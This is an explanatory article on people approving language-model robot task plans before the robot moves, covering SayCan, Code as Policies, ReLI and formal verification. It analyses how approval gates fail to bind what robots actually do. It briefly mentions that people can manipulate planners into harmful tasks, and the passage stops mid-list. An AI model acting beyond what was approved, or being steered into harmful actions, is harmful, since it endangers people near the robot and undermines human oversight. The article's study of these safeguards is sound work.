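# Human approval of robot task plans before execution

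## How a robot plan is written, approved and carried out

Some robots take instructions in ordinary language. A person types or speaks a request, a large language model (a program trained on text to produce more text) turns the request into a series of steps, and other software turns the steps into movement. Human approval before execution is a safeguard for these robots. The person reviews the steps and approves or rejects them before the robot moves.

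Researchers propose human approval because language-model planners make mistakes. In *HMCF*, which presents a framework for directing teams of robots by chat, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn that these models can produce infeasible or unsafe instructions. People can also manipulate a planner into a harmful task, and *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes a defence against this for robots controlled by language models.

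### From a request to a movement

A task plan sets out the steps, program or route that a robot is meant to follow, at a higher level than individual motions. In *ChatGPT Empowered Long-Step Robot Control in Various Environments*, Wake, Kanehira and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a request for a robot to take a sponge from the table, wipe the window with it and put it back. They also supplied a written description of the surroundings and a fixed vocabulary of robot actions. ChatGPT returned a task plan in the form of a list of actions from that vocabulary, along with a short explanation of each action and a prediction of where everything would be afterwards.

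Each entry in the list names a skill, a short behaviour that the robot already has. One skill grasps an object, and another moves a held object back and forth along a surface, as in wiping. Neither name includes the numbers that a motor needs. Wake and colleagues call the content of the plan the "what-to-do" and leave the "how-to-do", such as the type of grip or the robot's posture, to later stages. In their system, a person then demonstrates each planned step, and the software takes the missing values from the demonstration.

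The controller is the software that turns a skill or command into motions. HMCF adds a step before it: an assistant model sends a robot a broad command, such as searching an area, and the robot's own language model converts it into functions, such as moving to a coordinate, which low-level controllers translate into movements. Engineers may write a controller by hand or train one. A vision-language-action model is a trained controller that maps camera images and a text instruction, such as "pick up the sponge", directly to robot actions, often with no intermediate step that a person could read and approve.

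A person can say yes or no at several points along this chain. Here, pre-execution approval means accepting or rejecting the task plan before the robot starts to act on it. In the system that Wake and colleagues describe, the user checks ChatGPT's output every time, and the software saves the plan once the user wants no further changes. A second check could come later, when the grips and paths have values. Once the robot is wiping the window, the person can only stop or redirect it. Rejecting a task plan early wastes little work, but much of the robot's movement has not yet been worked out at that stage.

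How closely the robot follows the plan depends on whether execution is open-loop or closed-loop. In open-loop execution, the robot carries out the steps as written, and camera input does not change the remaining steps. If the robot drops the sponge, it still goes on to wipe the glass with an empty hand. In closed-loop execution, the robot uses new observations to choose what to do next. One robot can use both, since a controller may correct the arm's position hundreds of times a second while the list of steps stays fixed. Wake and colleagues assume a static scene, in which only the robot's own actions change anything between planning and execution, but they acknowledge that real homes are different.

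Replanning means changing the remaining plan after execution has begun. In HMCF, a robot that meets unsuitable terrain or runs low on battery reports the problem, and the assistant model reallocates the tasks. Some recent systems decide one action at a time. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), the language model proposes motion targets and gripper commands and predicts what it will observe. Software checks that the robot can physically make the movement, runs it for a limited stretch and returns a new observation, which the model uses to choose its next action. An approver at the start of such a task would see a goal and a first move but no complete plan.

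This approach is now close to the state of the art. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, can steer a robot arm from camera images and adjust to feedback without special training for the task. Its average success rate over 42 simulated tasks was only 22.48%, but the best purpose-trained controller averaged 19.34%.

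### What the approver sees

A list of steps is the quickest form to read. It shows the order of the work and the objects involved, so an attentive reader can spot a missing step. Wake and colleagues found, for example, that ChatGPT sometimes left out the step of opening a container before putting something inside it. A list does not show distances, forces or paths, and its wording may be less precise than it seems. In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the example of an instruction to move an object left, which does not specify how far, whose left or which object. SayCan, an early Google system that chooses from a set of skills, produces plans as lists of steps.

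A language-model program is code that a language model writes and the robot runs, as in the system Code as Policies. Wake and colleagues had ChatGPT write one in which the robot picks up a tin of spam, holds it near the camera, checks the date, then throws the tin away if it has expired and shelves it if it has not. The approver can read both branches, which a plain list of steps cannot show. However, the approver cannot know which branch the robot will take until the camera has seen the label, and the date check appears in the program only as a name. Approvers who cannot read code also cannot check the program.

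A behaviour tree presents the same kind of logic in a branching diagram of actions and conditions. A reader has to trace the branches to find out what the robot should do if a condition fails. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), a language model rewrote trees for handling a jug and for wiping a tray with a sponge. The researchers recorded the sponge's actual position and the force it exerted on the tray during the wiping, which a diagram drawn beforehand cannot contain.

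For a mobile robot, such as the Mars rover Perseverance, the plan may be a route drawn on a map that shows where the robot should go and which areas it should avoid. The robot's response to something blocking the route depends on the controller and isn't shown on the map.

The fullest way to present a plan for approval is a simulated preview. With SHRIMP, a user describes a tabletop task, and a language model writes a plan of high-level steps, each made up of smaller ones such as moving to a position, grasping and releasing. A physics simulation then plays the plan with copies of the two robot arms and the objects on the table. The user can see whether a bowl dropped at the edge of a bin lands inside or falls off the side, which a list of steps would not show. However, the preview can be inaccurate in ways the user cannot see. SHRIMP locates the objects with a single depth camera, and the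 real grippers only approximate the torque that the simulated ones apply, so a grip that holds on screen could slip on the table. In a study with 35 participants, Schroder and colleagues found that the full interface gave people a stronger sense of control and made the robot more transparent than a version without a visible plan. A sense of control is valuable, but it does not mean that a user will catch a faulty plan.

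### A yes-or-no gate

ReLI (Nwankwo, Özdenizci and colleagues, 2026) is a system that lets people direct a wheeled or four-legged robot by text or speech. Its developers tested it in 140 languages. A language model splits the request into actions and attaches details such as a target object, distance or speed. If the plan has several steps, the software asks the user to approve it and waits for a reply.

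The software converts that reply, *c*, into a string of numbers, ψ(*c*), which represents its meaning. It then combines those numbers with a fixed set of weights, **v**, and looks at the sign of the result:

- if **v** · ψ(*c*) > 0, the robot executes the plan;
- otherwise, the software discards the plan.

The rule depends on the meaning of the user's reply, so the user does not have to say a specific word. "Proceed" and "that is correct" both count as approval. In one exchange, a user replied in Chuvash, a Turkic language, that the plan was correct but that the robot should not execute it, and ReLI treated the reply as a rejection.

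The rule either accepts or rejects the whole plan. If a user answers "yes, but go round the table", the reply must score above or below zero, so either the robot runs the plan without the detour or the user begins again. A score barely above zero has the same effect as an emphatic yes. The automatic check in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) has a third option for such cases. It can authorise, reject or defer a command. It defers when a command lacks critical information, and asks the user a question where an answer would help.

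ReLI's robots carry out short tasks, typically of one or two actions, without approval. One such test instruction has the robot drive forward three metres at half a metre per second, pause, and describe its surroundings. ReLI's basic movement commands of this kind involve no obstacle avoidance. The number of steps doesn't reliably indicate how much harm a task can do, since a single drive across a room can do more damage than a long series of questions about what the camera sees. In *AuthGuard-R*, the number of approvals an action needs rises instead with a risk score based on factors such as the object, the place and the force involved.

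For longer journeys, the user mainly approves the destination. Navigation software uses the robot's position, the destination and a map to compute the path.

Nwankwo and colleagues tested the system without its approval gate, leaving the rest unchanged. Task success, the share of trials in which the robot completed the intended task, fell from 94.32% to 72.43%. They attribute the fall to misread or unintended plans that the gate would have stopped before they reached the robot. That is plausible, and the difference is large, but they don't report how many faulty plans users rejected or approved, or how many sound plans users rejected. They also don't state how they counted discarded plans in the success rate.

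The gate's measured effect on the success rate depends on how rejected plans are scored. Suppose that a planner gets 72 of 100 plans right and users reject exactly the other 28. If each rejection counts as a failed trial, the success rate stays at 72%. If rejected plans are left out, it rises to 100%, although the robot has completed no additional tasks. A third possibility is that users rephrased their requests and obtained better plans, which would be a real gain. Removing the gate also lowered ReLI's accuracy in interpreting instructions from 94.56% to 90.22%, even though the gate operates only after interpretation is complete. This hints that the gate affected which attempts were scored, or that users made second attempts. The published figures cannot separate these explanations, so they support the claim that the gate made a difference in these trials, but the share of wrong plans it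 caught remains unknown.

### Approving a plan and correcting it

A refusal in ReLI ends the plan, but other systems let the user explain what is wrong and receive a revised version. When Wake and colleagues asked ChatGPT to add another upward movement to a plan for lifting a can of juice to a higher shelf, it did. They then tried the procedure on 14 kitchen tasks in a household simulator. Five of the plans (36%) were correct at the first attempt. Feedback corrected the other nine, seven of them after one message, one after two and one after three.

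Two features of the test make the method look better than it is. First, the feedback came from an automatic checker that stood in for a user with knowledge of task planning, and Wake and colleagues built it to detect the types of error they had already found. A householder might not notice that the plan never opens the microwave. Second, the test measured plan success, the share of tasks whose plan is judged able to achieve the instruction, and no physical robot carried out the plans. The 36% figure is also out of date because the model was GPT-3.5, but the procedure is still in use. SHRIMP's users can put a new request to the model, or reorder the steps and change their values by hand, and can go back to an earlier version if a revision makes the plan worse.

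After a correction, somebody has to read the revised plan as a new plan. In the study of behaviour trees, users made 24 requests for changes and rated four of the results as only partly satisfying. In some of these, the model had made only part of the change, and in others it had added changes that nobody had requested. A user who checks only the step under discussion would miss an addition elsewhere. Wake and colleagues raise a related problem with long conversations, in which the user's intention may be lost because earlier feedback no longer fits within the amount of text that the model can take in.

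Correcting a plan improves it but does not authorise it. A user may revise a plan several times and then confirm the final version. In HMCF, however, people may send new instructions to one robot or to all of them during the work, and the robots' own language models check that the new tasks are feasible before the robots carry them out. The design does not require a person to approve the revised plan as a whole.

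Suppose the owner of the window has read the plan, corrected it once and approved it. The controller still has to work out the arm's path and how hard to press on the glass, and the sponge may no longer be on the table by the time the arm moves. What does the approval commit the robot to, and does it still hold once the plan changes?

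## What approving a list of skills fixes and leaves open

When a person approves a list of skills, the approval fixes which named skills the robot should use and in what order, but very little about how it should move. SayCan, an influential design, does not even produce a complete list to approve before the robot moves. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of SayCan on a wheeled robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper in an office kitchen. SayCan's language model, PaLM, is several generations old, but a better model would still not provide a complete list in advance, because SayCan alternates between scoring skills and carrying them out.

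### How SayCan chooses each step

SayCan takes an instruction, such as a request for help with a spilled drink, and a fixed set of skills. Each skill has a short name in plain words ("pick up the sponge"), a controller, and an affordance score, which is the robot's estimate of how likely the skill is to succeed in the present scene. Algorithm 1 in the paper then repeats five operations:

1. The language model scores how well each skill's name would serve as the next step, given the instruction and the names of the steps so far.
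2. The robot computes an affordance score for each skill from its current state.
3. The software multiplies the two scores.
4. The robot executes the skill with the highest product.
5. The software adds that skill's name to the language model's text and starts again, with the robot in its new state.

The loop ends when "done" has the highest product. If *i* is the instruction, *k*₁ to *k*ₙ₋₁ are the steps already taken and *s*ₙ is the state before step *n*, each candidate skill *k* receives

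score(*k*) = L(*k* | *i*, *k*₁, …, *k*ₙ₋₁) × A(*k* | *s*ₙ)

where L is the language model's score and A is the affordance score. Ahn and colleagues multiply the two because they assume that a skill that fails makes no progress, while a skill that succeeds makes progress with a probability equal to L. On that assumption, the product is proportional to the chance that the skill moves the task forward.

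The formula depends on the scene only through A. Computing A for the second step requires the state that results from the first, which does not exist until the robot has acted. At the start of the task, an approver could therefore see only one skill and its score.

Under Algorithm 1 in the SayCan paper, the list of steps grows by one entry each time the robot executes a skill, so it is complete only when the work is over. Google Research's *PaLM-SayCan* page also says that the robot executes the chosen step and then repeats the scoring in the new state. Lin, Agia and colleagues (2023) read the design the same way in *Text2Motion*. They object that SayCan predicts no multi-step plan, so nobody can verify before execution that the plan meets safety criteria or ends in the right state. Other descriptions can suggest that SayCan produces a full plan first. In Google Research's *Towards Helpful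 Robots*, the language model turns the instruction into a sequence of steps, and the software filters the sequence to find the most feasible plan. The SayCan paper also prints complete numbered lists, such as "find a sponge, pick up the sponge, bring it to you, done".

A person could instead approve each skill when the robot selects it. The longest task that Ahn and colleagues demonstrated had 16 steps, so the person would have to answer 16 times, each time without seeing the next step.

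### Two ways to obtain a list in advance

One way to get the full list before execution is to have the language model write it without the later affordance scores. Ahn and colleagues tried two versions of this. In one, the software always took the skill with the highest language score. In the other, the model wrote freely and the software matched each line to the most similar skill name. Human raters judged 67% and 74% of the resulting plans valid, against 84% with affordance scores. The gap was widest for instructions whose correct plan depended on the starting state, such as putting a can on the far counter when the robot might already be holding it.

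A list written this way is no longer checked against the scene. The approver can do part of that check, since someone standing in the kitchen knows whether there is a sponge. That person may not know whether this gripper can lift a wet sponge off a flat counter, which is the kind of information the affordance score provides. A newer language model that accepts camera images could take the starting scene into account, but the list would still rest on guesses about every later scene.

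The other way is to predict the missing scores. Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023), in *SayCanPay*, have a language model propose actions, use trained models to estimate whether each action is feasible and how much it will contribute in the long run, and search for the best sequence. Text2Motion also predicts the physical state after each skill. Each of its skills comes with a function Q that estimates the chance of success and a dynamics model that predicts what the skill will do to the scene. The planner predicts the state after the first skill, evaluates the second skill in that predicted state, and continues to the end of the list. The estimated chance that the whole list succeeds is the product

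Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Q_H

for a list of *H* skills. Six skills with a 95% chance each would give about 74%. The language model also translates the instruction into goal conditions, such as two boxes being under a rack, and the planner returns a list only if a predicted state meets one of them. An approver could then see a complete list, the expected result and an estimate of the odds.

Planning ahead can also improve the robot's work. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a robot must use a hook to pull a blue box within reach, and where it grips the hook determines whether the box comes close enough. A system that scores only the current step doesn't account for this when choosing a grip. On a set of tabletop tasks, Text2Motion succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 13% for earlier language-based methods. Lin and colleagues chose tasks in which early movements constrain later ones, so the gap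 would probably be smaller for a task like fetching a drink.

Prediction requires knowledge that a household robot may not have. Text2Motion assumes a separate vision system has already supplied the relevant objects and their positions. It leaves exploration to future work, so it does not cover a step such as "find a sponge", whose result depends on what the robot sees. The predictions can also be wrong. A trained success estimate may be high for a skill that makes no sense, such as putting down a dish the robot isn't holding. Text2Motion guards against this by training several copies of the estimator and rejecting a skill when the copies disagree too much.

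Text2Motion's predicted states may be wrong, so after each skill the software observes the actual state and recomputes the grasps, placements and pulling distances for the remaining skills. It does not ask the language model for a new list. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which presents the same planner, states that the entire planning process occurs before execution. This is true of the list of skills but not of the motions. A person who approved the list would get exactly those skills in that order, but the software would settle the motions after the approval.

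### An example with a sponge and a towel

The following example and its numbers are invented. A robot scores skills as SayCan does, and its owner has approved a list of skills for wiping a window. The next step is "pick up the sponge". Before the arm moves, somebody puts a cereal box in front of the sponge.

| Skill | Language score | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge (in view, at approval) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
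| Pick up the sponge (now behind the box) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Pick up the towel | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

A robot that scores the skills again takes the towel, which the owner never approved. This might be harmless, or the family might use that towel to dry dishes. A robot bound to the list reaches for the sponge with a one-in-ten chance of success. It may knock the box over, and in open-loop execution it moves on to wiping even if it missed the sponge. SayCan has a related weakness because it adds the chosen skill to the language model's text whether or not the skill worked. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot easily react when a skill fails despite a high score. The robot could instead stop and ask the owner, but then its designers need a rule for when a change requires re-approval.

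The robot chooses the towel once the sponge's affordance score falls below 0.16 / 0.6, or about 0.27. In SayCan, the raw value at which this happens would depend partly on calibration. The trained estimate for picking something up does not behave like a probability, so Ahn and colleagues rescale it. Raw values of 0.2 or less become 0, values of 0.5 or more become 1, and values in between are scaled linearly. They chose these cutoffs by experiment. With them, the robot would switch to the towel at a raw value of about 0.28, and the window's owner would not know how to interpret that number.

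Other SayCan affordance scores depend less on the scene. Putting an object down always scores 1, even on a crowded counter, because Ahn and colleagues found that the language model could put picking before placing. "Done" always scores 0.1 so that the process can end when no useful skill is feasible.

Rescoring often helps. In a real example on their project page, Ahn and colleagues show the language model giving its highest score to "pick up the sponge" when that was impossible. The low affordance score lowered the product, and the robot chose "find a sponge" instead. Most owners would welcome that substitution, but the same calculation leads to the towel, and it contains no term for what the owner approved.

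### What an approved list stands for

A trajectory is a robot's full movement, including its position, speed and force at every moment. An approved list of skills covers every trajectory that the controller could produce from any state the robot may meet.

Call the list *P*. Let *S* be the set of states in which the robot might begin, and let *T*(*P*) contain every trajectory that can result from starting somewhere in *S*, running the first skill, running the second from wherever the first ended, and so on. Let *A* be the set of trajectories that the approver would accept. The approval is sound, in the sense that a yes guarantees acceptable behaviour, only if

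*T*(*P*) ⊆ *A*

which means that every trajectory in *T*(*P*) also belongs to *A*. A reviewer who reads "pick up the sponge" probably pictures one trajectory, in which the arm comes down from above and lifts a sponge that is in plain view. If that trajectory is acceptable, the reviewer has checked one member of the set. The set can be very large. If each of four skills can unfold in ten noticeably different ways, the list already allows 10,000 combinations.

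The cereal box adds a starting state that the owner did not consider, so *T*(*P*) gains new trajectories, such as those in which the arm knocks the box over. The towel is a separate problem, because no trajectory in *T*(*P*) involves picking up a towel. If the robot may rescore its skills, the owner has in effect approved every list that the scoring rule could produce, and *P* is only the most likely one.

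A condition that rules out every unacceptable trajectory is too strict, because any gripper can slip. A workable version would keep the probability of an unacceptable trajectory below some small limit, and set that limit lower where the possible harm is greater. Affordance scores don't measure this probability, because they estimate whether a skill will succeed. Ahn and colleagues define success with a reward of 1 if human raters judged that the robot had carried out the command, and 0 otherwise. By this definition, a robot that knocks a glass off the counter while reaching for a sponge still succeeds if it picks up the sponge, while many failed grasps do no harm.

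### What planning theory proves about abstract steps

In automated planning, a high-level action can usually be carried out by many different sequences of basic actions, called its refinements. *Angelic Semantics for High-Level Actions* (Marthi, Russell and Wolfe, 2007) describes a high-level plan by the set of states that at least one refinement could reach. If that set includes a state that meets the goal, some refinement works, and the planner can commit to the plan before finding the details. The semantics is "angelic" because the planner itself makes the remaining choices in favour of its goal.

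This result concerns whether one good refinement exists, whereas a sound approval requires every permitted refinement to be good. Suppose the robot can carry the sponge to the window by going round the table or by squeezing between the table and a child. Either route is enough to show the planner that the plan works, but the owner needs to know that the robot will not take the second one. Under the opposite assumption, which computer scientists call "demonic", an adversary makes the open choices, and a plan counts as correct only if it works whatever the adversary chooses. Approval is closer to that case because the owner does not control which option the software will select.

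Part of the angelic theory carries over. Marthi and colleagues use upper and lower approximations of the reachable set. An upper approximation contains every state that the plan could reach and possibly some that it could not. If none of those states has broken glass on the floor, then no refinement of the plan ends with broken glass on the floor. An approver could use this guarantee, but it holds only if the model describes the actions correctly, and it covers only where the plan ends, not near misses along the way. The theory also deals with uncertainty about choices that the planner has yet to make, so it does not account for a cereal box that appears after planning unless somebody has put such events into the model.

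A second body of work covers whether a robot can carry out an approved list at all. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) describes hierarchies in which, if a problem has a detailed solution, the planner can turn every abstract solution into a detailed one without going back to choose another abstract plan. It also gives conditions that guarantee this property and that a computer can check efficiently. A robot whose hierarchy has the property would never have to abandon an approved list because of a dead end in its own model.

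Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, call the property a strong requirement that is "not often met in practice", and they analyse how the amount of computation needed for planning depends on the probability that an abstract plan can be refined. When refinement fails, as *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning* explains, the search algorithm has to look for another abstract plan. For a planner working alone, this takes extra computing time. If a person has approved the first plan, the second plan is still unapproved, even if it is a good one.

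Neither theory proves anything directly about SayCan, because the theorems apply to actions with formal descriptions of their effects. SayCan's skill for picking things up is a neural network that produces movements from camera images, and nobody has written down the set of states it can reach. The theories are still useful because they separate three claims that a reader of the list could easily confuse: that some way of carrying out the plan exists, that the robot will find it, and that everything the robot might do instead is acceptable. Downward refinement concerns the first two, within the formal model, but an approver also needs the third to be true.

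### What a skill name leaves open

Wolfe, Marthi and Russell, in *Decomposed Hierarchical Planning*, list the decisions involved when a robot tidies a room. Somebody or something has to decide which object to put away next, where the robot should stand, where and how it should grasp the object, how it should bend every joint, what path the arm should follow and how much effort each joint should apply. A skill name such as "pick up the sponge" answers part of the first question. In SayCan, the details that matter most to an approver depend on the following:

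| Left open by the name | What settles it in SayCan |
|---|---|
| Which object | For "find" and "go to", the software uses a known location. For "pick up", the controller works from the camera image and the words, which do not distinguish between two sponges. |
| Grasp | The trained controller sets the position and angle of the gripper and when it closes. |
| Path | The trained controller moves the arm and can also shift and turn the wheeled base. For "put down", a motion planner computes the path. |
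| Speed | The controller settles it. Ahn and colleagues give no limit. |
| Force | The controller settles it. Ahn and colleagues give no limit, although "put down" opens the gripper once it touches a supporting surface. |
| Nearness to people | The user's location is one of five places that the robot knows. "Bring it to you" sets no minimum distance. |

Some of these entries would move the robot in ways a reader of the list doesn't expect. "Pick up the sponge" sounds as if it moves only the arm, but the controller can also drive the base during the pick. That movement matters more than the choice of sponge if a child is sitting on the floor beside the robot.

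Wolfe and colleagues stress that the decisions depend on one another. In the hook example, a reviewer would have to know how far the hook must pull the box in the next step before approving the grip. Adding more detail to each line of the list would therefore give the reviewer more to read without necessarily making the plan easier to judge.

The meaning of a skill name can also change while the list stays the same. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024), which develops a formal account of abstraction for software agents, presents this as an advantage because engineers may be able to adjust the detailed levels of a system without changing the abstract ones. In the SayCan project, a controller that outperformed its predecessors in tests was tried in the real kitchen and then added to the system, so "pick up the sponge" could produce different movements from one version to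 the next. If a household saves an approved plan for reuse, as the software that Wake and colleagues describe allows, a software update can change what the robot does when it follows the plan, even if the plan's wording stays the same.

### Well-tested skills with known limits

Defenders of list approval reasonably reply that the owner does not need to imagine every trajectory if engineers have already tested the skills and limited what they can do. On this view, the testers are responsible for how the robot picks up a sponge, and the owner only decides whether it should pick one up now. The set of possible trajectories, *T*(*P*), depends on the controller, and engineers can shrink it before any owner sees a plan, for example by capping the arm's speed or keeping the robot out of part of a room.

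SayCan's developers did much of this work. Operators steered ten robots through 68,000 demonstrations over 11 months, and the team added 12,000 successful episodes that the robots performed by themselves. Raters marked episodes in which a robot collided with its surroundings or disturbed irrelevant objects, and the team excluded these from the data the controllers learned to imitate. For each test, the team varied the objects' positions and added one or two distracting objects, and an operator recorded success or failure. By publication, they had run 366 evaluations on real robots. They also kept drawer opening out of the main system because it was not consistent enough for long tasks.

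This evidence supports the claim that the robot can usually pick up a sponge. It offers less support for claims about what else the robot might do during an attempt, because the published results record whether each attempt succeeded but not whether there were collisions. Removing collisions from the training data makes the controller less likely to cause one, but does not prevent it from doing so.

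Ruling out rare accidents also takes many trials. Each round of testing sampled 18 to 48 skills of a given type. If a robot made 48 attempts without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 attempts without a collision, and the result would apply only to scenes like those in the test.

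Running skills in sequence can also create situations that testing each skill separately may miss. An operator reset the scene when necessary during the tests, but in a task, each skill starts with the robot and objects wherever the previous skill left them. Ahn and colleagues had this problem with a trained skill for placing objects upright. Training had not prepared the controllers for an object the robot had just picked up, and some objects, such as a bag of chips, have no upright position. The team therefore used a conventional motion planner for placing.

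A limit that the software or hardware enforces is stronger evidence than a test record because it applies to trajectories that nobody has tried. If the arm cannot move faster than a set speed, that remains true when a box hides the sponge, the controller has changed since the approval, or the robot reaches for the towel. An owner who knows about such a limit can reasonably worry less about how the robot will move. But the limit does not settle whether the robot may use the towel. To settle that, the owner would have to say in advance which substitutes are acceptable.

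## What approving a robot program fixes and leaves open

A program can include distances, speeds, repeated steps and rules such as "use the blue towel if the sponge is out of reach, and otherwise ask". Approving a program can therefore settle more of what the robot will do than approving a list, if the robot runs the code the person read. But in the best-known design of this kind, the language model keeps writing code while the robot works.

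### How Code as Policies writes and runs a program

In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Codex, an OpenAI language model trained to write code, to control robot arms and a wheeled kitchen robot. The prompt lists the available functions, gives example instructions with the code that carries them out, and ends with the user's instruction. Codex then writes Python code for that instruction.

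The code calls functions that engineers supplied. Perception functions return information from the camera, such as an object's position. Motion functions move the robot, for example by picking up one object and putting it on another. Codex combines these functions with arithmetic, conditions and loops.

Codex may also use a function that nobody has written yet. The software searches the new code for missing functions and has the language model write each one, along with any missing functions that those call. In one example, the code needed the area of an object in the camera image, so the model wrote a function that multiplies the width and height of the box around the object.

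Writing code in layers, with some functions called first and defined later, made it more reliable. On 37 robotics programming problems, the largest Codex model's code passed human-written tests 95% of the time when written this way, compared with 81% when the model wrote everything at once. However, the top layer of such a program consists largely of function names, and a reader has to look elsewhere to find out what the functions do.

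Before running a language-model program, the software checks that the code contains:

- no import statements;
- no special variables whose names begin with two underscores;
- no calls to `exec` or `eval`, two Python functions that run text as code.

If the code passes, the software runs it with `exec`. These restrictions make it harder for the generated code to load other software or to run code that the check has not examined. But the check has no rules about where the robot may go, how fast it may move or what it may pick up. A program that carries a knife towards a person could pass, and so could a loop that never ends.

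### A loop that moves a block

In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a table holds a red block, a blue block, a red bowl and a blue bowl. The user tells the robot to move the leftmost block toward the right for as long as that block is the red one. Codex answers with five lines:

1. `block_name = parse_obj('the left most block')` finds out which object fits the description. The function `parse_obj` is another language-model program. When the robot reaches this line, Codex receives the description and writes code to interpret it, and the software runs that code to get a name, such as "red block".
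2. `while block_name == 'red block':` repeats the next three lines for as long as the name is "red block".
3. `target_pos = get_pos(block_name) + [0.3, 0]` gets the block's present position from the camera and adds 30 centimetres to the right.
4. `put_first_on_second(block_name, target_pos)` picks up the block and puts it down at the new position.
5. `block_name = parse_obj('the left most block')` finds the leftmost block again, and the program goes back to line 2.

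For this description, Codex wrote code that lists the two blocks, gets their positions and returns the name of the one with the smaller horizontal coordinate. A person who approved the five lines beforehand would not have seen that code. Liang and colleagues do not specify whether line 5 reuses it or has Codex write it again. They set Codex to choose its most likely output, so the same prompt should produce the same code. But the prompt includes the list of objects and can include earlier instructions, and a change in either could change the code.

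The five lines also leave the number of moves open. Suppose that the red block starts *d* metres to the left of the blue one, the blue block stays still and the camera is accurate. The robot then moves the red block

⌊*d* / 0.3⌋ + 1 times,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Take an invented table that ends at 80 cm, with the red block at 10 cm and the blue block at 50 cm. The robot moves the red block to 40 cm and then to 70 cm, and stops. If the blue block is at 75 cm instead, the red block is still the leftmost at 70 cm, so the robot tries to put it down at 100 cm, which is 20 cm beyond the edge. On Liang and colleagues' real table, the motion function lowers the gripper until it touches something. Past the edge, the gripper would continue below the tabletop unless another limit stopped it. An approver would have read the same five lines in both cases.

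An approved program can also fail because the robot detects objects incorrectly. Liang and colleagues attribute many failures on real robots to inaccurate detection, and one of their detectors found blocks more reliably when the software called them "squares". If the detector confuses the two blocks, the program runs exactly as written but moves the wrong one.

Different parts of the system therefore settle different parts of the robot's behaviour:

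| Part of the behaviour | What settles it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Order of operations and the 30 cm step | The five lines | Before approval |
| Meaning of "left most", and which objects count as blocks | Code that Codex writes for `parse_obj` | During the run |
| Positions of the blocks, and whether the loop repeats | The camera, through `get_pos` | During the run, on every pass |
| Path, speed and grip | The motion function and the controller | During the run |

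Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) draw a similar boundary in *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of systems built around generated code. Programs can process camera data, estimates of the physical world and statements of what a person wants, but they argue that perception, physical state and human intent are not themselves code. An approver who reads every line still has to judge these separately.

### Three versions of the program to approve

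The robot's designers have to decide how much of the code to show the approver. The five lines alone are quick to read, and they fix the loop and the distance. Anyone who approves them also accepts whatever Codex later writes for `parse_obj`. If Codex counted the bowls as blocks, or took "left" to mean the robot's left when the user meant their own, the five lines would look the same.

A fully expanded program also includes the code behind every generated function. The approver can then see that the bowls do not count and that "left most" refers to the horizontal coordinate. To prepare this version, the software has to call the language model for `parse_obj` in advance. It can do so here because the description appears in the program, but not if the program builds the description during the run, for example from a label the robot has yet to read.

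Expanding the program is not enough if the robot can still call the model during the task. The approver has read one answer from the model, but the robot may act on a different one. This matters most when the scene has changed since the approval, because the model then receives a different list of objects.

Designers can close this gap by switching off code generation during execution. The software stores the expanded program, runs only the stored code, and stops if the task needs a function that is missing. Approval applies to a known program only under this restriction. The model can still write a program in layers, filling in the missing functions before approval, but the robot can no longer interpret a new description halfway through a task. That may rarely matter in a tidy workshop. A household robot, however, might stop often, and each stop would require new code and another approval.

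Switching off code generation shrinks the program's set of possible trajectories, *T*(*P*), because the robot can no longer act on unread code. The set still includes a trajectory for every arrangement of the blocks and for every mistake the camera might make. For example, if the blue block were at 75 cm, the stored program would still reach for a point beyond the edge of the table.

### Reading the numbers in a program

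Liang and colleagues argue that people can interpret their robot's plans because the plans are code. This is an advantage over a list of skills. When told to move a block "a bit to the right", Codex chose 10 centimetres, and an approver can see that number and object to it. When a user told a robot to repeat a movement "faster", the code raised the speed setting from 0.1 to 0.2.

However, the approver has to know what the numbers refer to. In the loop with the red block, moving right adds to the first coordinate. In another of the paper's examples, the code moves a drinks can to the right by adding to the second coordinate. In a third, a positive speed in the first direction drives the robot backwards. An approver who assumes positive means forwards would reject a correct program and might approve one that drives the robot the wrong way.

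Liang and colleagues assume that every instruction is feasible and acknowledge that, before trying a response, "we cannot tell if a response will be correct a priori". In their simulated tests, with instructions and objects that had not appeared in the prompt, the robot succeeded in 80% of trials on multi-step tasks and 62% on tasks that required exact spatial reasoning. They published no success rates for the real robots. Codex is now several generations old and newer models write much better code, but an approver still needs a way to find the remaining mistakes.

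### Proving that a program obeys a rule

Formal verification is a way of searching for such mistakes without running the robot. The user writes a rule in logic, and software examines every possible run of the program, within a simplified model of the world, for one that breaks the rule. Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, applied it to programs that GPT-4o-mini wrote for an outdoor driving robot. The robot had to turn right at an intersection, subject to this rule:

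G(pedestrian → X ¬ publish velocity)

G means "at every step", X means "at the next step" and ¬ means "not". Whenever the robot observes a pedestrian, it must not send a move command at the next step.

GPT-4o-mini wrote two programs for the turn, and only one passed verification. After stopping, the other sent a velocity command without checking again for pedestrians. The verification software returned a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks the rule, in which another pedestrian arrives between the stop and the command. When Yang and colleagues ran the failing program on the robot, it sent a command to move even though it had observed a pedestrian.

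A reviewer could easily approve the failing program, since it includes the stop they would look for. The mistake lies in the time between two commands. In an indoor example, a robot had to fetch a backpack from a lounge and could ask for help only when both a person and the backpack were present. The software found that someone might answer "no" and take the backpack away, and the robot would then ask the next person for help with the missing backpack. Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal this case.

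The method has three steps:

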